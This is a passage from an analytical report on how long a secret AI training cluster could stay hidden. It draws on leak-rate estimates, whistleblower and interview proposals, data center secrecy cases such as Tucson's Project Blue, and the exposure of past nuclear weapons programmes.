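One of those choices was to count whole institutions. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be 100 times higher. This error and the omission of secrets that were successfully kept bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

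Hagen also reports an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed these scandals weren't conspirators. Whitehurst, for example, had not taken part in the fraud he found. Hagen replies that they did at least work inside the institutions. That seems right, and it means that a colleague who was never meant to know about a hidden cluster may be the person who exposes it.

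Some of the mathematics was wrong too. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader's comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the formula for a shrinking group let the probability of exposure fall over time, which would mean an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*. His main results didn't change because they assumed a constant number of people. The correction did not address an objection from another reader in nmrqip's thread, who argued that three such different cases can't support any general rate.

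The cases show that information can be available for a long time before anyone acts on it. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, and Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public. Hagen notes that a secret needs to last only until it has served its purpose. For a hidden cluster, that might be the end of one training run.

### Telling the public and telling a foreign service

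All three scandals became public, but a foreign intelligence service doesn't need a public leak. It can recruit one insider and learn where a site is without the public, or perhaps even the project's own managers, noticing. Snowden took enormous personal risks, whereas a recruited source may earn money and can hope never to be identified.

An intelligence service can also choose whom to approach. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the most capable cyber-espionage organizations as having more than 1,000 personnel, some of whom could recruit agents at every level of an AI project while others attacked its computers. These organizations can check what a source tells them against satellite images or intercepted messages, so a remark too vague for a newspaper to print might still be useful to them.

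Recruitment therefore adds a second rate to *r*. If the two rates were equal, 2,000 insiders would pose the same risk as 4,000 would without recruitment, and the chance of keeping the secret for three years would fall from 55 to 30 percent. But nobody can estimate this rate from public cases, because both the service and the source try to keep a successful recruitment secret.

A government that accuses another based on a spy's report may have to withhold its evidence to protect the spy, and Baker and colleagues note that other countries will find such claims hard to check. Even so, they report that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They also suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would have an interest in catching the other's violations.

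A project can try to prevent leaks by screening and monitoring its staff. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two authorized people to approve sensitive tasks and watched employees for unusual behavior, according to AI Frontiers. A standard US government background check can take months or years. Such measures probably reduce leaks, but they also slow a project down and limit whom it can hire. By some measures, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers originally come from China, so an American project might struggle to screen many of the people it wanted.

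### Hiring, moving and falling silent

If a project asks scarce specialists to live at an isolated site, as the Manhattan Project did at Los Alamos, many may refuse. Dean Ball, a policy researcher whom AI Frontiers interviewed, expects that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. Everyone who turns down an offer knows that somebody is hiring, and has less reason to stay loyal to the project than the people who accept.

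A project may not have to move many people. Sella Nevo, who led a study on protecting AI models at the research organization RAND, told AI Frontiers that the strictest security would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models. The rest could perhaps stay in their usual offices. A large company could also reassign existing employees, which would leave little for outsiders to see.

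The pool of leading researchers is small enough to watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its draft treaty would let officials monitor where researchers with relevant experience work. The paper cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

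Researchers who join a secret project may also stop publishing papers or speaking at conferences. On its own this is weak evidence, because people also stop when they change jobs, fall ill or join a company that keeps its research private. Suppose that 10 percent of 5,000 researchers go quiet in a year for ordinary reasons, and that a secret project takes another 100. An analyst would find 600 silent researchers, and only one in six of them would be on the project. If 20 of the 600 had studied the same narrow problem and moved to the same city within a few months, that would be much more suspicious.

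### How would whistleblowing and interviews work?

An agreement could make it easier for employees to talk to verifiers. Baker and colleagues propose formal programs in which the two meet face to face, because a government might monitor an employee's phone and computer. The monitored country would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building under the verifiers' control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that no one would attract suspicion by staying longer than others.

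During a visit, an employee could use a supervised computer to check what their employer had declared about their work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but would not see the screen. An engineer who had worked on a large training run might notice, for example, that the declaration described a much smaller one. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on what an employee could disclose.

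Programs could also reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10 and 30 percent of the fines their information helps collect, and it reported awards of about $600 million in 2023. Large rewards might tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the report.

Interviews might also catch people who didn't intend to reveal anything. If ten employees have to support the same false account, their answers may conflict. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

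A completely hidden facility poses a problem for both methods, because its staff won't be on any list of people to interview. Verifiers could use publication records and social media to look for missing researchers, and check whether the people they meet know what their supposed jobs require. Talking to employees of known suppliers might work better, but verifiers would have to be selective, since the chipmaker TSMC alone has nearly 100,000 employees. Some relevant groups are much smaller. A cheater would probably need hardware security experts to tamper with monitoring built into chips, and one academic estimated for Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field.

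Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or are working in related fields. They also propose placing auditors inside high-risk organizations and offering whistleblowers money and asylum. Their draft allows the researcher's home government to oversee the interviews, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. This oversight could discourage researchers from reporting violations, because few people will accuse a government while one of its officials is listening. The private visits that Baker and colleagues propose look more promising.

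Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy even in the United States. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would prohibit employers from discriminating against people who report security vulnerabilities or violations involving AI. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from speaking up, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to a committee in May 2025. The bill would cover warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or an employer, but it might not protect someone who took evidence to foreign inspectors.

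In an authoritarian state, a domestic law of this kind would do little if the government itself ran the project. The government could stop employees from traveling, watch them at home and punish their relatives. Asylum helps only people who can get out, and perhaps only if their families can come too. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how reliable whistleblowing and interviews would be, because a determined government might choose a small, loyal staff and limit what each person knows. Grimes's rates offer no guidance here, since all three come from a country with a comparatively free press. Foreign intelligence services could still recruit employees, but counterintelligence would make that harder.

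### Will automation shrink the staff?

AI systems now do some of the work of AI researchers, and an operator can control them in ways it can't control people. It can record everything they do, erase their memory of it and keep them inside the facility. If a few dozen people could direct thousands of AI agents, a project would have fewer potential whistleblowers and less need to recruit specialists. It could also use AI to monitor its remaining employees.

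The change has already begun. Baker and colleagues describe AI models as increasingly capable of software engineering and AI research, and Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies claimed in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. But these are the companies' own claims, and even if they are right, they don't show that a much smaller staff could train a frontier model.

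Even a large reduction in research staff might do little to hide the site. In the earlier example, 500 of the 2,000 insiders know the project's purpose. If those 500 are the researchers and their managers, and AI replaces 400 of them, 1,600 people still know that the site exists, and its chance of staying secret for three years rises only from 55 to 62 percent. The chance that nobody reveals the project's purpose rises from 86 to 97 percent. Automation would therefore mainly reduce insider evidence of the project's purpose, which satellites and power records can't replace.

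People still have to pour the foundations, connect the transformers, install the cooling pipes and replace failed parts. Baker and colleagues expect projects to keep needing human builders, maintenance staff and organizational leaders even if AI takes over the engineering. They also raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

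It would also be harder to limit what each person knows in a smaller team. When hundreds of researchers each handle one part of a project, a foreign intelligence service may have to recruit several of them to understand it. If 20 people direct AI agents that do all of this work, any one of those people might be able to describe the whole project.

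## What do neighbours, permits and publicity reveal?

People who live near a data center site can learn about the project without meeting anyone who works on it. They see surveyors and earthmovers, read notices of council meetings, and worry about their water and electricity bills. In the United States they often have to work out whose project it is, because developers of ordinary commercial data centers routinely hide the customer and sometimes the whole plan. Cases where this secrecy failed show which records expose a cover story and how long that takes.

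### How developers keep a project quiet

Quartz (2026) describes how developers usually keep a project secret. A shell company, which exists mainly to hold property, buys the land, so the land record shows the shell's name instead of the real owner's. In states such as Delaware and Nevada, people can form such a company without disclosing who owns or directs it. A land option reserves a parcel for the developer before any public review. An intermediary may negotiate for a buyer it does not name. Developers also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal what they learn.

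Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) often come with code names. In Louisiana, officials who sign them are not allowed to name the company, and each project gets its own code name, according to Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026). State Representative Danny McCormick didn't know that Amazon was planning a data center in the parish he represents until the plans became public. He also didn't know that other legislators from the area had signed NDAs.

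NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 projects in Virginia. A code name and an NDA are therefore almost no evidence that a facility is clandestine, because most innocent projects have them too.

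Companies give several reasons for the secrecy. While a developer is comparing sites, it doesn't want competing towns to know which properties it is considering. In The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat*, Amazon's cloud division said that cloud companies often keep expansion plans confidential for competitive reasons. Wes Cummins, who runs the data center developer Applied Digital, points to securities law. Because his company is publicly traded, an official who knew about a new campus could break insider trading rules without realizing it.

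Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, argues that NDAs also let companies bring more people into the talks. That makes a project harder to keep secret, because a developer who wants land, tax breaks and a power supply has to confide in many officials, and each signed agreement adds a document to a government file. Reporters who requested such documents in Louisiana found at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, covering data centers and other projects.

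### Project Blue in Tucson

Project Blue is a planned data center campus on 290 acres near Tucson, Arizona. County administrators were discussing it with a real estate firm by 2023. The table covers the project from the first known agreement to the approval of its power supply.

| Date | Event | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A county official signs an NDA that names Amazon Web Services | Nothing at the time |
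| June 2024 | The county signs an 18-month NDA with the developer | Nothing at the time |
| June 17, 2025 | County supervisors approve the rezoning and sale of the land, 3–2 | The plan, but not the operator |
| July 14, 2025 | The city releases a 47-page development agreement | Expected water and energy use |
| About July 21, 2025 | A local news site publishes the contents of a county memo | Amazon as the intended operator |
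| August 6, 2025 | The city council votes unanimously not to annex the land | Strength of the opposition |
| October 1, 2025 | The same news site reports on the 2023 NDA | A promise of up to five years' secrecy |
| December 10, 2025 | State regulators approve the power agreement | The company buying the power |

A public records request exposed Amazon's role. On July 7, the news site Arizona Luminaria asked the county for emails and memos that mentioned "Project Blue", "Data Center" or related terms. The county handed over a one-page profile that identified the company. The mayor and the other city officials who answered the reporters' questions said they had not known which company it was.

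County administrator Jan Lesher later said her staff should have removed Amazon's name from the memo. The county then refused to release the same memo to another newspaper, the Arizona Daily Star. The exposure therefore depended partly on a clerical mistake. But the county later released the 2023 agreement, which also named Amazon, as Arizona Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025) reported. Without the mistake, the name might still have come out a few months later, although the county may have been less careful with the agreement because the name was already public.

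A filing by the local utility was more useful than the owner's name for estimating the cluster's size. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, and Tucson Electric Power needed state regulators to approve the power supply for the first phase, which their documents put at 286 megawatts (MW) or more by 2028, according to Construction Reporter's *Controversial Project Blue in Arizona Has Amazon Connection, Says Report*. At 1.5 kW per chip, that would power at least 190,000 H100s. One county supervisor had mentioned 1.3 gigawatts, apparently for the whole campus, which would be more than four times the 286 MW minimum.

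The filing also helped connect the companies involved. The city's development agreement was with Humphrey's Peak Properties. After regulators approved the power deal, Arizona's attorney general contested their decision, citing a lack of transparency. Her office's *Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval* identifies Humphrey's Peak Power as the buyer and Beale as its affiliate.

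The council voted against annexing the land, partly because of the secrecy, the Arizona Daily Star reports. Without annexation the project couldn't get city water, and Beale switched from water cooling to air cooling. Amazon then withdrew because the new design didn't suit its operations, according to three sources in the Arizona Daily Star's *Amazon pulls out of Tucson data center project*, and Beale began negotiating with Meta. The records had correctly identified Amazon as the planned operator, but they could not establish who would eventually run the chips.

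### A secret that lasted until the announcement

A project in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, stayed secret for almost as long as its backers wanted. In December 2024, officials at the state's economic development agency began signing NDAs with Applied Digital that used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Residents heard rumors toward the end of 2025, but officials either didn't answer their questions or said the details were confidential.

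The local development board signed its own NDAs in January 2026 and approved the deal on April 23, in a public meeting with little discussion. In May, the state announced the project, a $3.6 billion campus now called Delta Forge 1. Its first phase would draw 300 MW, enough for about 200,000 H100s. At an angry town hall in June, residents learned that an environmental study existed but that the company and officials would not publish it. By late August, crews had put up fences and were clearing the ground.

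Rumors reached residents about five months before the announcement, but they did not reveal the company or the size of the project. Records requests later showed how many officials had known. The signers included at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal. As far as the published account shows, none of them exposed the project before the developer was ready.

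Nearby West Feliciana Parish took the opposite approach with a $10 billion data center. The parish president, Kenny Havard, signed no NDA, and the parish posted the water, power and land agreements on its website. So NDAs are not essential to such deals, even in a state with a reputation for secrecy.

### What a shell company's papers can show

Investigators in Ohio worked from the shell companies instead. A council member in the village of Mount Orab had signed an NDA with a company called DB Stu LLC, and a local television station published it. It was almost identical to an NDA that J5 LLC had reportedly asked an official in the city of Piqua to sign. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* concluded that Meta was behind the project, based on the matching NDAs and a name that recurred in the corporate filings of several Meta data center companies.

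The conclusion is plausible, but these clues are circumstantial. Two companies might use the same standard contract because they share a law firm, and someone who sets up companies professionally might appear in the filings of many unrelated clients. The clues are stronger together because two coincidences are less likely than one, but they are still weaker than a county memo that names the company.

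Employees' biographies can provide a weaker clue. In Maryland, The BayNet noticed that a senior executive at the developer Rowan had spent nearly 12 years at Amazon's cloud division, helping oversee its data center expansion. Many people in the industry have worked for Amazon, so his career is weak evidence of who Rowan's customer is, though it might give a reporter a reason to ask.

### How long could a finished site stay hidden?

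The known cases of commercial secrecy show how long officials can keep a negotiation secret, but not how long anyone could hide a running 300 MW data center. Rapides Parish kept its project quiet for about 17 months, and officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, hid a $1 billion Meta project for more than a year, according to Wisconsin Watch. But the secrecy in Rapides ended before large-scale construction, and for most of that time there was little or nothing to see. Pima County's supervisors voted on Project Blue in public before the developer had bought the land.

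Construction makes secrecy harder. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, as saying that construction workers "tell the whole town." She calls such a project the "worst kept secret ever." Her remark is only an impression, but it fits the earlier estimate that construction accounts for much of a project's exposure to leaks.

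The sample is also biased. Reporters can write only about projects they have discovered, just as Grimes estimated leak rates from conspiracies that had been exposed. A small data center that never provoked an argument would not appear in any of these investigations. But the owner of a large commercial site will eventually want tenants, and will usually stop hiding it. The missing cases are therefore more likely to be small sites than large ones.

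### Permits and the Memphis turbines

A permit application can reveal a site's equipment before the equipment arrives. Data center developers wait at least a year for large backup generators, so an application that lists them may be available long before the chips start running.

The gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis show what such records can miss. The site was public knowledge, and the dispute was over what was running there. In July 2025, Arizona Luminaria reported that the data center had 35 temporary methane gas turbines, and that none had the pollution controls federal law usually requires, because of what it called a regulatory loophole. The area has the state's highest rate of asthma hospitalization, and one resident had complained to Politico of being unable to breathe at home.

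The aerial photographs discussed earlier showed more turbines than the permits covered. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that investigators should not rely on infrastructure permits alone. A missing permit is therefore only weak evidence that a site has no generators of its own, especially where the rules treat temporary equipment differently.

Counting turbines doesn't establish how much power a site uses, because turbines vary in size and some may be spares. An aerial photograph can show how many are installed, and a thermal camera could help show which are hot. To estimate the power reaching the chips, an analyst would also need to know each turbine's model and roughly how hard it was running.

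The neighbors complained about air quality, which they could do without knowing anything about AI. People living near a secret site might likewise report noise or fumes from a supposed warehouse, and an inspector who came to check the exhaust might ask why the building needed so much electricity. Many ordinary power plants and factories also run gas turbines, so a complaint would only be a reason to look more closely.

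### New limits on secrecy agreements

Lawmakers in more than a dozen American states have introduced bills to restrict data center NDAs, but by August 2026 only Delaware's had cleared the legislature, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Business groups have opposed the bills. Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would stop state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing agreements that keep the public from learning about data centers capable of using at least 100 MW. The state Senate passed it 20–0 on June 11 and the House 37–3 on June 24, which left it to the governor to sign, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026).

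Some fairly large clusters would fall below the 100 MW threshold. A facility built to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months would need about 75 MW at 2025 efficiency, so a local government could still sign an NDA for it. More efficient chips would let even larger clusters stay under the threshold.

In August, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro banned NDAs on data center projects for the agencies he oversees. The New Jersey Senate passed a bill to ban them in the autumn, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). At a hearing on September 1, a North Dakota legislative committee considered banning NDAs for all industrial projects. An amendment would let agencies protect information that state law already makes confidential. The governor thinks the bill is unnecessary, News From The States (2026) reports.

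Florida chose a weaker rule. Lawmakers removed a proposed NDA ban from their data center bill before passing it, according to Local 10's *Florida lawmakers pass bill to regulate tech companies’ data centers* (2026), and Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) confirms that the law Governor Ron DeSantis signed has no such ban. The law does shorten how long Florida's economic development agencies can withhold certain information about a company's data center plans. They can still withhold it for 12 months, but Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484* explains that they can no longer extend this by another 12.

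The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, reports that Pima County adopted a rule on NDAs after the argument over Project Blue. All NDAs now expire 90 days before a county body votes on a project, and the county must then disclose every detail. This would let developers compare sites in private but give residents three months to object, and investigators a predictable date to check for disclosures.

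Microsoft voluntarily promised in March 2026 to stop using NDAs with local governments, Amazon followed in October, and OpenAI made a similar pledge in the week of the November elections. Saxena notes that these promises don't always cover partners or contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state agency.

These measures mostly concern what public officials may promise to keep secret. A shell company can still buy the land, and officials can't disclose a customer's name if nobody has told them. The measures should make it easier to learn where large commercial data centers will be built and how much power they will use, but they will do less to identify who controls the chips. They also don't require a national government to disclose a classified project.

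### When a project advertises itself

Most operators eventually want publicity because they need investors, staff and customers. Applied Digital treats a new campus as information that could affect its share price, so it has reason to keep quiet during negotiations and tell shareholders once a deal is done. Such announcements often give a site's cost, power supply and opening date. But companies can exaggerate their progress, as the satellite images of the Khazna and xAI sites showed, so an announcement is good evidence of a plan but weaker evidence of a working cluster.

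Tenders, in which a buyer publicly asks suppliers to bid, may list quantities and a delivery address, but the buyer might later change or cancel the order. Job advertisements can be informative when they don't fit the cover story, such as a logistics company advertising for 30 engineers with experience of training large AI models. Scientific papers often describe the computers that researchers used, and a paper about an experiment on 20,000 chips is good evidence that the researchers had access to that many, though perhaps in someone else's data center.

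A model can also reveal that its developer had a large cluster. The size of a training run is approximately:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The factor of six comes from the roughly six operations the computer does per parameter for each token: about two to produce the model's output, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the parameters used are counted.

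Suppose a company releases a model with 500 billion parameters, all used for every token, and says it trained the model on 30 trillion tokens. The run would have required about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. About 43,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed could complete it in two months. If the company's known data centers held only 5,000 H100s, the run would have taken more than 17 months, and an investigator could reasonably ask where the rest of the computing happened.

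The company might simply have rented chips. It might also have started with an existing model or given false figures. If it disclosed neither number, outsiders would have to guess the training compute from the model's abilities, which is much less reliable because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. This evidence also comes only after the run has finished, and a government that trained a model for its own use would not need to release it.

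### Would this work against a state that controls its records?

Strider, a company that sells intelligence, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American organization concerned with competition with China, tested how much Chinese public sources reveal about AI data centers. Their *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 207 such centers belonging to Chinese organizations. Of these, 106 were already operating, and their owners had announced the other 101. Where possible, the researchers recorded each site's address, dates, computing capacity, owners and suppliers.

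They also found that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. Public sources in an authoritarian country can therefore reveal much, including some information that would interest foreign intelligence services. But a supplier's military ties do not show that a particular data center does military work.

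The capacity figures need similar caution. Strider and SCSP counted more than 750 exaFLOPS (750 × 10^18 operations a second) across 184 sites, which is more than seven times the Chinese government's 2025 target for AI computing. The total would equal about 750,000 H100e if the sources measured operations at the precision used for the H100, which they may not have done. It also includes planned capacity, so it may partly reflect ambitious announcements.

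Chinese operators have reasons to advertise. Shanghai, for example, helps some AI companies pay for computing, and Hangzhou set aside 50 million yuan a year for smaller firms to buy it. An operator that wants these customers has to tell them it exists. A government cluster built for secret training would need no outside customers, so its managers could avoid this publicity.

The survey can't measure how easily anyone would find such a cluster, because it included only sites their owners had publicly announced before March 2025. A Chinese analyst had reported more than 250 AI computing centers completed or under construction by mid-2024, so Strider and SCSP's list was about four fifths as long. That ratio isn't a detection rate either, because the two counts may use different definitions and both seem to describe projects nobody was trying to hide.

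Nearly everything that exposed Project Blue depended on institutions that an authoritarian government could control. The county had to answer a records request, elected officials voted in public, the utility had to file documents with a regulator, and newspapers could publish what they found. If a government can classify the land record, order the utility to keep quiet and jail the reporter, these methods lose most of their value. Residents would still notice the construction, but foreigners might learn of it only through an intelligence source or a social media post that censors missed.

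Public announcements could still help foreign analysts set aside ordinary sites. Suppose satellites found 250 ordinary AI data centers and one secret one in a country, and a list like Strider and SCSP's covered 207 of the ordinary ones. Analysts could then concentrate on the remaining 44 sites. The lack of an announcement would justify a closer look at each, but any one of them would have only about a 2 percent chance of being the secret site.

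## How long did earlier secret programmes stay hidden?

Nobody has yet exposed a state's secret AI cluster, so the closest evidence of how long one might stay hidden comes from nuclear weapons programmes. These also needed large buildings, unusual equipment, scarce specialists and a government willing to punish people who talked.

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is usually making the material for it. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, and a uranium bomb needs the lighter uranium-235. Separating the two is called enrichment. Another route is to make plutonium from uranium-238 in a reactor.

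| Program | Start | Workforce | First outside suspicion | Confirmation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | Under way by 1942 | Nearly 129,000 at its peak | 1942, in the Soviet Union | By 1943 for Soviet leaders; August 1945 for the public | Missing journal articles and spies; for the public, the bomb itself |
| Iraq's enrichment program | 1981 | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, including weapons designers | Before 1991, but of the wrong technology | Mid-1991 | A lost war, a defector and UN inspections |
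| Natanz (Iran), enrichment | — | — | By the early 2000s | Early 2000s | Probably intelligence agencies |
| Fordow (Iran), enrichment | — | — | By 2009 | 2009 | Western intelligence, then Iran's own letter |
| Al Kibar (Syria), reactor | — | — | Before Israel bombed it | 2011, as "very likely" a reactor | Intelligence agencies |

The last three rows mostly follow *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which doesn't say when work began at those sites or how many people worked there. We therefore know how long only two of the secrets lasted. The American public knew nothing of the Manhattan Project for about three years, and Iraq hid the most advanced part of its programme for about ten.

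### Three audiences for the Manhattan Project

The American public found out about the Manhattan Project on August 6, 1945, when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. AI Frontiers counts builders, administrators and soldiers as well as researchers in the project's peak workforce. At Los Alamos, the laboratory town established in New Mexico in 1943, scientists had cover stories, could not discuss their work at home, and had to report any contact with people outside their usual circles. At the lowest leak rate Grimes calculated, a group of 129,000 would have only about a 20 percent chance of keeping a secret for three years. The project may have done better because most of its workers knew too little to expose it.

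Five days after Hiroshima, the government published an official technical history, the Smyth Report. Officials expected journalists and tens of thousands of former employees to start disclosing details, and they wanted to choose what became public.

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, it apparently still did not know how far the project had got. Of the five cases, this is the clearest success in keeping a programme secret from a foreign government, but Germany was losing a war at the time, and a rival in peacetime would have more opportunity to look.

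The Soviet Union knew about Western work on a bomb almost from the start. The physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, while serving in the army in 1942 he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their governments had classified the research. The Nuclear Museum confirms that he wrote to Stalin that year to urge more nuclear research.

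Flerov's inference was stronger than one based on a few quiet researchers, because a whole field had stopped publishing at once. If the journals would normally have carried 20 such articles, the chance of finding none by luck would be *e*^−20, or about two in a billion. But a bomb project wasn't the only other possible explanation, because the war had also moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. Soviet intelligence reports helped settle the question. The same inference would be harder to draw about AI today, because companies already keep much of their research private and people might not notice if they published even less.

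According to an archivist's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, Stalin started a small program to build nuclear weapons in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by both his scientists and intelligence reports. Spies eventually delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which made Soviet scientists more confident that it wasn't American disinformation. They copied the design for their first test, on August 29, 1949.

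The Americans took years to discover which secrets they had lost to Soviet spies. British and American investigators identified Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important spies in the Manhattan Project, only in 1949, after decrypting Soviet messages.

The Soviet discovery came early enough to matter, but Soviet leaders were slow to use it. Even after the work of 1943 and 1944, Kurchatov complained to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory". The Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without any spies, so the leak may have affected when it got one more than whether it did.

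### Iraq and the obsolete machines

Iraq's program stayed hidden even though international inspectors regularly visited the country's declared nuclear sites. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to declared facilities, according to Baker, but the inspectors' job was to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) valued the equipment and labor the program used between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion and estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

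The most advanced part of the program used calutrons, a type of machine that the United States had built during the Second World War. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and accelerates them through a magnetic field, which bends their paths. For atoms with the same charge and energy, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of their mass, so uranium-238 follows a curve about 0.6 percent wider than uranium-235 does. After a half circle with a radius of one meter, the two beams land about 13 millimeters apart, and separate containers can collect them. Each machine produces very little, so a bomb program needs many of them and a lot of electricity.

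The United States gave up calutrons soon after the war because they were slow and inefficient. American analysts therefore discounted the possibility that Iraq was using them, and most experts thought it was trying to build centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq did work on centrifuges too, but anyone who looked only for those would have missed the method closest to producing a bomb. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* adds that the details of calutrons had been public for decades, so the analysts had misjudged what a government would choose to build.

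In *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer, 2001), the physicist André Gsponer, an outsider to the program, claims to have concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons. His account is weak evidence that a clear signal existed, because he didn't write a report on this until 1995, four years after the discovery, and Davis and Kay date the program's start to 1981. Even if he did reach that conclusion in 1979, he didn't publish it in time to warn anyone.

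The secret came out because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire of February 1991 required Iraq to accept UN inspections. An Iraqi engineer who defected revealed that much of the program had survived the bombing and that the calutrons had almost entirely escaped detection. At the Tuwaitha research center, inspectors found two buildings near the known reactors emptied of equipment and records, and one building razed. In June 1991 they found calutron equipment.

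Iraq never got a bomb, but the detection of its programme was hardly timely. Without the war, Iraq might have had enough uranium by 1992 or 1993, though it still had other problems to solve. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* describes a bomb design about 120 centimeters across that was nearly complete in early 1991, but Iraq did not expect to finish a missile wide enough to carry it until 1993.

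Someone judging whether a country could train a large model might repeat the analysts' mistake by assuming the country needs the newest chips. A larger number of old chips can do the same computing if the operator will pay for the electricity.

### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

Baker doubts the common belief that an Iranian dissident group discovered Natanz, and finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the site, which the agency then investigated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead credits the agency's own monitoring system with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment. Baker's account is more persuasive because Baker traces how the agency learned of each site. If the agency needed a tip, a similar body for AI modelled on it would need one too, however good its inspectors were.

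Iran disclosed the Fordow site to the International Atomic Energy Agency in a 2009 letter, shortly before Western governments announced that they knew about it. Iran reportedly wrote the letter only after learning that Western intelligence had found the site. An observer who saw only the letter might have taken it for voluntary compliance.

Both discoveries came before Iran had a weapon and gave other governments time to respond. They did not end the enrichment program, which Iran later expanded openly. It is hard to say whether anyone had seen and misread earlier signs at the two sites, because intelligence agencies publish little about how they find such places.

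Israel learned of Al Kibar in time to bomb it. The IAEA received the intelligence only after the bombing, so its inspectors never saw the building intact and did not conclude until 2011 that it had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria's explanations helped to undermine its case. For example, it said that some suspicious material was for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed it as material for filtering acid.

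### The programs nobody found

Like Grimes's leak rates, the table leaves out secrets that nobody exposed, so it understates how long secrets last. Suppose ten programmes began, five came to light after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and the other five stayed hidden for more than 20. A historian who knew only about the first five would report an average of six years.

Baker acknowledges the problem but doubts that many successful nuclear programs remain unknown. Governments want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which both depend on others knowing about the weapons. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. New leaders and changed incentives have also led governments to reveal old programs, as in South Africa and Libya.

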